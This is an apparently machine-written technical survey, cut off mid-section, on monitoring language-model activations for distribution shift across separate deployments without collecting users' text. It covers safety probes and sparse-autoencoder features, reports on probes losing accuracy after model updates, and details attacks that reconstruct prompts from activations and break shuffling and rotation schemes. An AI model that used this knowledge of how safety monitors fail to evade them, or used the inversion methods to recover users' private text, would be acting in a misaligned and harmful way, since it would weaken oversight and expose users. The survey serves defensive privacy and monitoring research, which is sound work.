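# Privacy-preserving monitoring of model activations for distribution shift across deployments

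## Model activations, separate deployments and the privacy problem

Privacy-preserving monitoring of model activations is a group of techniques for detecting changes in how a language model is used or how it behaves, when the model runs in many separate places and nobody may collect the users' text. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Activations, which the model computes anyway when it answers, carry information about what the user asked and how the model is handling it. A change in their distribution can therefore be an early sign of a new form of misuse, a new kind of customer or a faulty update, but the same information makes them sensitive. Most of the techniques were developed for other kinds of data before today's language models existed, so it is unclear how well they work on activations.

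### Activations, probes and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which an embedding layer turns each token into a vector and a stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network that works on each token separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received, so each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole stack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) monitor Google's Gemini by reading activations from a single layer in the middle of the model, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

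A conversation of 3,000 tokens produces 3,000 activations at every layer, which is more than most statistical tests can use. Pooling reduces them to one vector per conversation or per user, either by averaging, a = (1/n) Σ xⱼ, or by selecting one token, often the last in the prompt. In an average over 10,000 tokens, a malicious passage of ten tokens has a weight of one in a thousand, so a fleet-wide monitor built on averages can miss it. Kramár and colleagues replaced averages with maxima over tokens in some of their detectors because averaging hid short harmful passages in long prompts.

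A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour from activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and compares it with a threshold. Kramár and colleagues' best probes detected cyberattack requests as well as a prompted language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google DeepMind has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes compete with strong text classifiers and that the two make uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use probes even when the text is available. But someone has to choose beforehand which property a probe predicts, so a pattern that no one has thought to label may leave its score unchanged.

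Sparse autoencoder features cover more ground. Single entries of an activation are hard to read, since one entry often responds to several unrelated subjects; the usual explanation is that the model packs more concepts into the vector than the vector has entries. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activation in a much longer list of learned directions, few of them active at a time. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two steps as

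f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

where x is the activation, f(x) the list of feature strengths, σ a function that sets low values to zero, and x̂ the reconstruction. Training penalises both the error between x and x̂ and the number of non-zero entries in f(x). The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), released autoencoders for the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Each autoencoder has about 65,000 features and keeps 50 or 100 of them active per token. One feature was strongly active when a model slipped into Chinese halfway through an English answer, and suppressing it stopped the slip. A weekly count of how often each feature fires would therefore be a rough inventory of what a model has been dealing with. Two deployments can compare such counts only if they run the same model and the same autoencoder, because each set of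 features belongs to one layer of one model.

Activations can be collected from a live service with little slowdown. Yu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 6% under moderate online load with their software, DMI-Lib, and between 0.4% and 6.8% for offline batches. The link between the graphics processor and main memory limits how fast activations can be copied. Above that limit, the operator must either slow the service or skip some requests. If requests are skipped, busy hours drop out of the sample, which can itself look like a distribution shift.

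### Three causes of a shift

A pooled activation depends on the model's weights, the deployment's setup and the user's input. The setup includes the system prompt, which is the operator's instructions at the start of every conversation, and the tools the model can call. A change in any of the three shifts the distribution of activations, and a test based only on activations cannot show which one changed.

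Most people think of distribution shift as a change in inputs. With the model unchanged, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and their remedies did not fully cover multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

The evidence on altered models is more systematic. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, altered the models in up to twelve ways and reran the same test prompts, so changes in user behavior could not explain any drop in performance. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains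 a small addition to the weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information lost the most accuracy by this measure, and probes for refusal lost the least. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still present but its direction in the activations had changed.

These figures measure damage to probes, which is narrower than distribution shift. A probe reads one direction out of thousands, and shifts in the other directions don't affect its AUC, so the 1.9% figure does not prove that quantization leaves the distribution unchanged. After fine-tuning, a monitor that compares this week's activations with a reference from before the update may raise an alarm even if users' behavior has not changed.

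Evidence is thinnest on how activations shift when the surrounding text changes, though the mechanism is clear, since attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. In a mentorship project under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Ho put the words "Hitler mode:" before otherwise identical questions about a model's character, as a crude stand-in for a new system prompt. Most models' answers changed substantially. Ho could then predict a model's answer to one such question from its answers to others with similar activations, but did not measure how far the prefix had moved the activations overall.

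An operator can narrow down the cause by keeping a fixed set of prompts and replaying them after every alarm. If the replayed activations match the old ones, the users have changed. If they differ, the operator replays the prompts again with the old system prompt and tools restored, to check whether the model itself has changed.

### What one instance can miss

An instance is one separately run deployment of a model, such as a customer's installation, a regional service or a device. For example, a fleet might have 200 instances, each with 1,000 users a week. Each week, every instance averages each user's activations into one pooled activation, a vector with 4,096 entries. The average has to leave out a few tokens with extremely long activations, because a single one could dominate it. The Qwen Team filtered out such activations, which most often came from the first token of a sequence. The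 instance then divides the pooled vector by a constant that all instances fix in advance and, if the result is longer than 1, shortens it to length 1. The fleet produces 200,000 vectors a week, or about 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which is little enough data to send to one place.

Suppose that one user in a thousand shows an unusual pattern of use and that this rate doubles. A typical instance goes from one such user a week to two. With an average of one, chance alone gives two or more in about a quarter of all weeks, so no operator would investigate. Across the fleet of 200 instances, the weekly count goes from 200 to 400, and it normally varies by only about 14. The doubling is therefore clear in the total, even though it can't be detected in any single instance's log. Comparing instances also helps identify the cause. A shift that appears in all 200 on the day of a model update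 points to the update, while one confined to a single instance points to its users or its system prompt.

### Why the data stay apart

Two accounts from Microsoft describe the obstacle. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a company that runs several language-model services, such as enterprise assistants, consumer chat and coding agents. Each service has its own model stack, logging pipeline and compliance boundary, which user data may not cross. Some of these boundaries come from internal policy, and others from laws such as the European Union's GDPR and the American health-privacy statute HIPAA. When the enterprise service catches an attack, it is not allowed to pass the prompt to the consumer service, where the same attack may continue unnoticed for months. The paper offers this delay as motivation and does not count any cases, but the reasoning is consistent with the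 arithmetic above.

In the other account, the boundary is between a service and its own developers. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Raw interactions are not allowed to leave the production environment, and the people who build the test sets often see no real traffic. Under a scheme named PROXYDRIFT, only labels and simple measurements, such as query length, leave that environment.

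Contracts can have the same effect as law, when a customer agrees to run a model only if the vendor never sees its employees' conversations. On a phone or laptop, the text may never reach a server. Sending activations instead of text still carries a privacy risk, because activations can sometimes be decoded back into the input. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) identifies this risk when considering a setup that runs a model's first layers on the user's machine and the rest remotely. Ho's suggestion to use stored vectors to audit deployments whose inputs and outputs nobody may read carries the same risk.

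### Who sees what

| Party | What it sees | What it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own text and the model's answers | Anything about other users |
| Instance | Text and activations of its own users | Anything about users elsewhere |
| Aggregator, which receives the instances' reports and computes fleet-wide statistics | Whatever the instances send | Any one user's vector, and in stricter designs any one instance's report |
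| Analyst, who reads the statistics and looks into alarms | Fleet-wide results | Whether a particular user contributed, or what |
| Outsider | Published results, perhaps intercepted messages | The same as the analyst, and the reports themselves |

One organisation may have several of these roles, which changes what it can learn. An aggregator that also runs 199 of the 200 instances can subtract their reports from the fleet total to recover the last one. A design that hides individual reports therefore depends on the assumption that most participants do not collude.

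### Differential privacy and the unit it protects

Against the analyst and the outsider, who see only results, the usual safeguard is differential privacy, which *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) counts among the most used approaches to protecting data. It is a property of the procedure that produces the results. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit, present in one and absent from the other. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

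Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ negligible, a result that had a 1% chance without a given user's data has at most a 2.7% chance with it. Whoever sees the result therefore learns little about whether that user's data was included. The term δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be very small because a procedure that publishes each user's record outright with probability δ satisfies the inequality. With 200,000 users and δ = 1/200,000, that procedure would expose one person a week on average.

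The inequality doesn't define the unit, and the guarantee depends on which unit is chosen. If the unit is one conversation, a user with 50 conversations is much less protected than ε suggests. With δ = 0 the bounds multiply, so ε = 0.1 per conversation becomes ε = 5 for the person, a factor of e⁵, or about 148. In user-level privacy, the unit is everything one user contributes. In the fleet of 200 that is a single vector of length at most 1, so adding or removing a user changes the sum of all vectors by at most 1. A person with accounts at two instances contributes two vectors, which doubles the bound. If the unit is a whole instance, the sum can change by 1,000, and hiding that change takes a thousand times more noise.

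A customer may still want that stronger guarantee. User-level privacy hides what any one lawyer at a firm asked about, but it does not guarantee that the procedure will hide facts about the firm as a whole, such as that half its lawyers spent the week on the same takeover.

The inequality constrains the final output, but a fleet's operator must also decide who adds the noise and whom users must trust until that output is released. Under local privacy, each user or instance adds enough noise to protect its own report before sending it. With distributed noise, each participant adds only a little, and the noise reaches the required level in the sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the participants' vectors but no individual vector. It adds no noise, and the sum can still reveal private information. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that when several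 parties train a model together, a malicious server can extract information about their data from sums alone.

### Systems that come close

Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no published system that collects activations from many instances, tests them for a shift and gives a formal privacy guarantee. A company could well have one that it keeps private or has described elsewhere. BinaryShield covers many services and uses local privacy, but it computes its vectors with a separate text-embedding model, and only for prompts that a service's defences have already flagged. PROXYDRIFT uses labels to compare whole distributions, and relies on those labels containing no personal information.

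*Shift Happens* (2025) comes closest to a complete design, for parties that train a model jointly. Each party uses a ready-made encoder to compute embeddings, which are much like pooled activations. It sends them encrypted to a hardware enclave, a sealed part of the aggregator's processor that the aggregator cannot read. A program in the enclave tests for shift using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples. The enclave protects the embeddings during the computation but does not limit what the results reveal afterwards.

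*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) addresses a different problem, detecting unsafe behaviour among cooperating AI agents. Several clients trained a detector together without pooling their records, and it worked where training on one client's data alone failed. But when half the clients had no unsafe episodes in their data, the detector's score fell to 0.522, almost chance, with the standard training method and reached only 0.578 with a modified one.

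Ho's project ended with the question of how much noise and shortening such vectors can take before they stop being useful for classification. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this for a fleet of instances under one formal privacy guarantee.

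## What activations reveal about the text a user typed

If an instance sends an aggregator the raw activations of a conversation, it has effectively sent the conversation. Anyone who has the same model can reconstruct short prompts exactly from one layer's activations, and long prompts with few errors. Disguising the vectors protects them less than the number of possible disguises suggests. There is much less evidence about how much text can be recovered from pooled activations or from averages over many users, which are mostly what a fleet-wide monitor would send.

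### Different prompts give different activations

Individual steps inside a transformer do lose information. Normalization, for example, rescales vectors of very different lengths to the same length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless proved that the model as a whole is almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts lead to the same activation. Let r(s; θ) be the final activation at the last token of prompt s in a model with parameters θ, and let θ_T be the parameters after T steps of training. Then, with probability one over the random starting parameters,

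s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T).

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the parameters. All the model's components are analytic (equal to a power series near every point), so this distance is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different activations is enough to rule out the first case, and the paper constructs one. Randomly drawn parameters therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activation. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

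The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions, random initialization from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. A designer could deliberately break it by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the proof also doesn't cover rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six real models, comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two identical. Models with weights quantized to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either.

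Two prompts can produce different activations that are still hard to tell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of the closest pair of prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance, so enough added noise can make two prompts indistinguishable.

It also gives no method for finding the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for that, SipIt, which recovers the tokens from left to right. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Once SipIt has the earlier tokens, only one token in the vocabulary produces the observed activation at the next position, so it tries candidates until it finds that token. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, but SipIt needs at most about a million trials to find the right one.

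The main test used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens, mostly ordinary sentences, with a tenth being random strings. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt from the activations of one layer, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt, while an older gradient-based method recovered nothing. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts run through a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, taking about nine minutes each. It still works with noise as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

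SipIt needs the model's weights and the activation at every position. A vendor that supplies the model to customers already has the weights, and it would have the activations if each instance forwarded them. Nikolaou and colleagues call such activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that anyone who stores or transmits them should have the same legal duties as for the prompt itself. Their results support that conclusion for complete sets of token activations.

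### Longer prompts and deeper layers

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations from deep layers, which represent a text more abstractly, reveal less about it. They used six models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker starts from a guess at the input, compares the activations it produces with the observed ones, and corrects the guess by gradient descent.

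The table gives results for 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. An exact match is a prompt that the attack reconstructed in full. Token F1 measures how much the tokens of the original and the reconstruction overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for layer 2 come from a variant of the attack for shallow layers.

| Layer | Exact matches | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
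| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Recovery gets worse with depth, though not steadily. The attack still recovered nearly a third of the prompts without an error at layer 16, a middle layer of the kind that activation monitors tend to use.

Dong and colleagues reconstructed even a long input, a medical question of 4,112 tokens, from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token F1 of 86.9. Many errors in their long reconstructions were near misses that hide very little, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, where it took seven times as long and ten times as much memory as on a small one. The extra time and memory might deter someone who wanted to read a whole fleet's traffic, but not someone interested in one person.

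The black-box setting suits an outside auditor, who lacks the weights but can run texts through the model and observe the activations. Dong and colleagues trained a translation model on pairs of texts and their activations to turn activations back into text. On short prompts from the same collection as its training data, it reached a token F1 of 96.9, higher than the white-box attack. Its accuracy depended heavily on having trained on similar text. With the 70-billion-parameter model as the target, it scored 90.8 on long mental-health questions and 60.4 on programming tasks. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives comparable examples from layer 37 of a model split across several machines. In one, the attack recovered almost all of a passage about a music video, with some wrong capitals and word endings.

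Dong and colleagues also tried to stop the trained attack by degrading the activations of Llama-3-8B. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Quantizing the model barely affected text recovery. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the input embeddings lowered the exam score to below 40%, but the attack worked almost as well as before. Stronger noise stopped the attack but lowered the exam score to chance. Setting 70% or more of the activation's entries to zero also brought the exam score close to chance, but the reconstructions still scored above 70 for similarity to the originals. That score indicates only partial recovery, since reconstructions without a single correct token scored 44 in another of the paper's tests.

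Laplace noise, the standard noise for differential privacy with δ = 0, did no better. At ε = 5,000, it reduced the model's quality slightly but did not make the attack less effective. An ε that large provides no useful privacy guarantee, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰⁰.

These results are less discouraging for monitoring than for the setting Dong and colleagues studied. They split a model between two machines, so the remaining layers had to produce a good answer from noisy activations. A monitor works on a copy of the activations, so the user's answer stays the same however much noise an instance adds. The noise does make the monitor's statistics less accurate, but it partly cancels across many users. The experiments still show that an operator cannot rely for privacy on the small amounts of noise that a running model tolerates.

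### Shuffled coordinates

Many designers rearrange the activation in a secret way instead of adding noise. The simplest method is a permutation, which reorders the vector's entries. *CENTAUR* (2024), a scheme for running a model on someone else's hardware, justifies this method on the grounds that a vector of 768 entries has 768! possible orders, far too many to try. The paper also reports that its reconstruction attack needed at least 75% of the entries in their original places. *PermLLM* (2024) makes a similar argument, citing more than 2¹¹⁷ possible permutations.

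The number of possible permutations matters only if the attacker has to guess. An aggregator that knows one text an instance processed, and can recognise the resulting shuffled vector, can compute the unshuffled vector itself and sort both to match their entries. If all the entries differ, this reveals the whole permutation. Shuffling also leaves the set of values unchanged, so an attacker can compare it with the values that candidate prompts would give. *PermLLM* acknowledges this possibility and avoids it by showing the shuffled values only to the user who typed the text. That protection is lost when an aggregator collects vectors from other people's conversations.

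KV-Cloak, a more elaborate scheme, also shuffles tokens. It protects the key-value cache, which stores two vectors per token and layer so that the model need not recompute them. KV-Cloak rotates each vector, adds a marker to one row of every block of tokens, shuffles the rows afresh each time, and mixes them with a second secret transformation. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the scheme with a prompt that repeats a single token. This makes all the rows of a block equal at the first layer, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position. A block of 16 tokens can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways, but the attacker sees only 16 distinct results. The differences between these results expose the secrets that KV-Cloak reuses across requests.

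Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 real user prompts and models of up to 32 billion parameters. It recovered all the tokens in every block, though not their order. A language model then put the tokens of 602 prompts in order, and the resulting texts had an average similarity of 0.947 to the originals, where 1 means identical. In 100 synthetic cases, even the unordered tokens were enough to pick the right password, card number or similar value from 100 candidates with an expected accuracy of 97.5%.

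The attack works only on the first layer's value vectors, each of which depends on a single token, and it requires the attacker to send requests under the same secrets as the victim. Changing the secrets stops an attacker from reusing what they learned. Yi and colleagues found the same collapse in the number of distinguishable shufflings in *PermLLM* and one other scheme, but carried out the full recovery only against KV-Cloak.

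A fleet-wide monitor has trouble meeting the condition that would make such a scheme safer. The aggregator can combine vectors from 200 instances only if they all use the same secret, so one dishonest instance could leak it. The aggregator can compare this week with last week only if the secret stays the same. If the instances change the secret and resend last week's vectors under the new one, the aggregator holds the same data under both secrets and can try to match the two versions.

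### Rotated coordinates and translation without pairs

To rotate activations, the instance multiplies each one by a secret orthogonal matrix, which mixes all the entries instead of only moving them. Rotation preserves lengths, angles and the distance between any two vectors. Preserving distance makes it appealing to designers of monitors, because maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel that depends only on distance gives exactly the same result before and after rotation.

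In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) modified the transformer so that a server can run it entirely in rotated coordinates. They tested GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B on medical text. Without rotation, looking up the nearest known token embeddings put the right token among the top ten candidates more than 35% of the time. With rotation, the best attack they tried did so at most 1.3% of the time. The model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 0.4% after fine-tuning.

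They do not claim that rotation makes recovery impossible. The server can still observe lengths, distances and repeated tokens. They also warn that reusing a key or knowing some of the texts may allow stronger attacks than theirs. In 4,096 dimensions, an attacker who knows some of the texts needs at most 4,096 linearly independent vectors, each known before and after rotation, to determine the matrix. An attacker who can use the service like any other customer could eventually collect that many.

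An attacker may not need any known texts at all. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from one text-embedding model into the coordinates of another without a single text whose embeddings they had from both. Their method, vec2vec, starts with two unrelated piles of embeddings. It trains a pair of translators under several constraints:

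- translated vectors must look like real ones to a network trained to tell them apart;
- translating a vector there and back must return the original;
- similarities between vectors must survive translation.

This can work because the relative positions of texts are much the same across different models, even though the models' coordinates are unrelated.

For encoders built on different base models, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases. On patient records, which were unlike the training text, the range was 1% to 60%. Jha and colleagues then ran an existing inversion method on translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pairs of encoders, the output revealed some information from 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. The reconstructions were rough but included names, dates and financial details.

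An aggregator with the model's weights could try to undo a secret coordinate system by computing undisguised activations from public text and aligning the disguised ones with them. A rotation preserves the geometry of the activations exactly, whereas vec2vec has to align two encoders whose geometry matches only approximately. Jha and colleagues' translator worked well with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder but failed almost completely with 10,000. The fleet of 200 instances sends 200,000 vectors a week. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) performs this kind of alignment with linear transformations, which include rotations.

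We can only infer that such an attack would work on rotated activations. Jha and colleagues used encoders trained to place similar texts close together, and a language model's layers are not trained for that. Both sets of training embeddings also came from the same collection of questions and articles, while an attacker would have to guess what a fleet's users write about. Still, the result removes the main argument for secret coordinates, which was that nobody could interpret the vectors without a key or matching examples.

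### Mixed tokens

Mixing combines the tokens without changing the coordinates. In Belikov and Fedotov's *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), a trusted processor arranges the activations of n tokens as the rows of a matrix H, draws a fresh secret matrix A, and gives an untrusted processor only U = AH. Each row of U blends all the tokens. The untrusted processor does the computationally intensive multiplication by the model's weights, and the trusted one undoes the mixing. Because A changes each time, an attacker cannot build up knowledge over many batches the way Yi and colleagues did with KV-Cloak.

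The fastest choice for A is an orthogonal matrix, but this has a leak, which Belikov and Fedotov derive in one line:

UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH.

HᵀH records how every pair of coordinates varies together over the batch, and the attacker gets it exactly. The scheme blurs it by adding secret random rows, called shield vectors, which number about 5% of the batch and are four to ten times as long as a typical activation. With these added, statistical unmixing and a trained neural network both failed to recover the tokens. The scheme's designers chose and ran both attacks, so these failures are weaker evidence than failed attempts by independent attackers would be.

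Mixing is poorly suited to monitoring. An aggregator that sees AH but does not know A cannot compute even the average activation. If A is orthogonal, the aggregator can compute HᵀH, which is useful for detecting a shift, but it can also do this for each individual batch. Shield vectors hide this statistic from both the attacker and the monitor. Their average effect could be subtracted over many batches, but they would then amount to added noise without a stated privacy guarantee.

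### Which entries are active, and how strongly

An instance could also send only the positions and values of the largest entries in each vector. Designers have usually regarded the values as the sensitive part. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) kept the largest 5% of the entries in an image classifier's activation and trained a network to reconstruct the picture from the positions, the values or both. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

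Reconstructions from the full activation scored 0.559, and those from the largest 5% of its values scored 0.435. Reconstructions from the positions of those values alone scored 0.428. Moving the values to random positions lowered the score to 0.145, about the same as random positions with no values (0.142). The positions therefore held nearly all the information the attack could use. On photographs of faces, the positions alone identified people far more often than chance.

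The size of a message is a poor guide to how much it reveals here. Sending only the positions takes about 0.29 bits per entry, compared with 16 for the full activation, which makes the message more than 50 times smaller but lowers the score by less than a quarter. The results also depended heavily on the attack. One that used only the classifier, without training pictures, scored 0.059 on the positions, and an auditor who tried only that attack would have declared them safe. The trained network did better with as few as 100 pictures.

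Sparse autoencoder features have the same two parts, a list of active features and a strength for each. With 50 of about 65,000 features active per token, as in some of the Qwen Team's autoencoders, the list alone can carry up to nearly 600 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17. There is also direct evidence that active features indicate particular words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) examines an autoencoder in which 76% of the features were each activated by a single token. An observer who sees such a feature fire can often guess the word, or small group of words, that the user typed.

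Neither work attacked lists of language-model features, so it is uncertain how much text an attacker could recover from them. The combined evidence is still a good reason not to treat a yes-or-no record of active features as anonymous. Rounding or omitting the features' strengths would remove information that is less revealing than which features are active.

### Token activations, pooled activations and averages

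SipIt, the attacks by Dong and colleagues, and the attack on KV-Cloak all use one vector per token. With 3,000 tokens and 4,096 entries per vector, the attacker has over 12 million numbers to recover a few pages of text from. A monitor that pools each conversation or user into a single vector gives the attacker far fewer numbers, and SipIt's step-by-step search no longer applies.

How much this protects the user depends on the kind of pooling. If the instance selects the last token's activation, the injectivity theorem applies, and that vector almost surely belongs to only one prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding that prompt efficiently to future work. The theorem doesn't cover an average over tokens, but counting bits doesn't rule out recovering the prompt from one. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits can hold about 65,000 bits, and 3,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 need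 at most about 52,000.

Jha and colleagues ran the closest practical test, using text embeddings, which also represent a whole text as one vector. Their results suggest that topics, names and other details can leak from a single vector even when the exact wording does not. Their encoders took short passages, mostly of 64 tokens in training, so the results may overstate what leaks from a long conversation or a week of one user's activity. They may also understate it, because most of the encoders produced embeddings with 768 entries, fewer than a fifth as many as the fleet's pooled activations have.

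The average of 1,000 users' vectors still holds only about 65,000 bits, or 65 per user, so nobody could reconstruct everyone's text from it. None of the attacks described here was run on such an average. But an aggregator that knows the number of users and the averages with and without one person can recover that person's vector, by the same subtraction that isolates one instance's report. An unusual user can also shift the average in a recognisable direction. How well averaging alone protects users therefore depends on what else the aggregator knows, which the instance cannot check before it sends its report.

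## Measuring a change in the distribution of activations

Even if none of these risks mattered and an operator could collect every pooled activation in one place, they would still have to choose what to measure, how to reduce two sets of vectors to a single number, and how large that number must be to prompt an investigation. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from image classifiers and recommendation models.

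### What to measure

The choice of layer matters because a network discards information on the way to its output. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) compared layers in small image classifiers. The method averages the network's response at one layer to training images from each of ten classes. It describes each new image by its distances from these ten averages and tests whether the distances have changed. On pictures of clothing, the test detected 44.9% of shifts using the last layer and 53.7% using the third-last, averaged over many kinds and strengths of shift. On handwritten digits, the figures were 51.9% and 56.4%.

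Language models have no fixed classes to average over, but example prompts can serve the same purpose. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) represents each input by its angles to 300 such examples, computed over all layers at once so that there is no need to choose a layer. A probe trained on these angles to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on one layer's activations. Bakker and Louizos use the angles mainly to transfer probes between models, but a shift test could use them too.

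The best tokens to measure depend on the change an operator expects, since activations at the last token of a prompt reflect what the model is about to do and an average across tokens reflects the main subject. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built small classifiers from sparse autoencoder features for 24 text-classification tasks. Mean accuracy was 72.8% with one layer and the last token, 77.1% with all 42 layers, and 79.3% when the classifiers could also use features that fired anywhere in the text.

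An operator can test the full vector, a probe's score or the frequencies of sparse features. Testing the full vector covers the most kinds of change but dilutes rare ones. In the fleet of 200 instances, suppose again that an unusual pattern of use doubles from one user in a thousand to two. The fleet-wide average moves by at most 0.002, because only one user in a thousand changes and two vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart. That is less than the difference of about 0.003 that sampling alone can produce between two weekly averages of 200,000 vectors. A probe for the pattern would show the doubling clearly, but the operator would have to know to build it.

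Sparse features are a compromise between the two, but they take extra computation because the encoder multiplies the activation by a separate row of weights for every feature. For Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, Spanioli and David estimate that computing 16,000 features at one layer takes 59 million multiplications per token. That is less than 1% of the model's own computation, which is roughly one multiplication per parameter. Memory is the tighter limit, since one encoder takes about 113 MiB and encoders for all 42 layers take 4.6 GiB that the server could otherwise use for requests.

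GateWatch avoids most of this by computing only the features its classifiers use, an average of 3.8 each, which takes about 14,000 multiplications per token. With 1,000 classifiers running at once, most of them synthetic stand-ins, the server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Probes built on small neural networks or full autoencoders cut throughput to 66–81% of normal when they read all layers and tokens. GateWatch's approach requires selecting features in advance with labelled examples. An operator who wants an inventory of all features has to run the full encoder, if necessary on a sample of the traffic. Spanioli and David measured classification accuracy and serving overhead, but did not test whether their features reveal a shift.

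Every test also needs a reference window. A fixed window, such as the first month after a model update, reveals slow change, but seasons and holidays will eventually trigger alarms. A rolling window, such as the previous week, adapts to the seasons but can miss a gradual shift. An operator can keep both, and should compare windows that contain the same days of the week. The operator has to rebuild both after an update to the model or the system prompt.

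### Five statistics and their blind spots

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the reference vectors and y₁, …, yₘ the current ones, each with d entries, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages. The simplest statistic is the distance between the averages,

‖x̄ − ȳ‖.

Computing the distance between mean activations takes one pass over the data and requires storing d numbers per window. This distance cannot detect a change that leaves the mean the same, such as when activations from two groups of users shift in opposite directions and cancel out. It is also dominated by entries with large natural variation.

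Adjusting for covariance corrects the second fault. The covariance matrix S records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ),

measures the difference in units of normal variation. A move of 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations in a direction where the data vary by 0.01, and as a tenth of one where they vary by 1. For d = 4,096, S has almost 17 million entries, and inverting it takes some 70 billion operations, which is a matter of seconds.

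Lack of data is a bigger obstacle. One instance's 1,000 weekly vectors vary in at most 999 dimensions, so a matrix S estimated from them has no inverse. The operator can estimate S from the whole fleet or add a small constant to its diagonal. The statistic still compares only averages, and it magnifies trivial changes in directions where activations hardly vary.

The Fréchet distance compares covariances as well. It treats each window as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the window's mean μ and covariance Σ:

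F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix square roots make it several times slower than the Mahalanobis distance. It cannot distinguish distributions that share a mean and a covariance, such as one round cloud and several tight clusters with the same overall spread. With few vectors, it is well above zero even when nothing has changed, so values are comparable only between windows of the same size.

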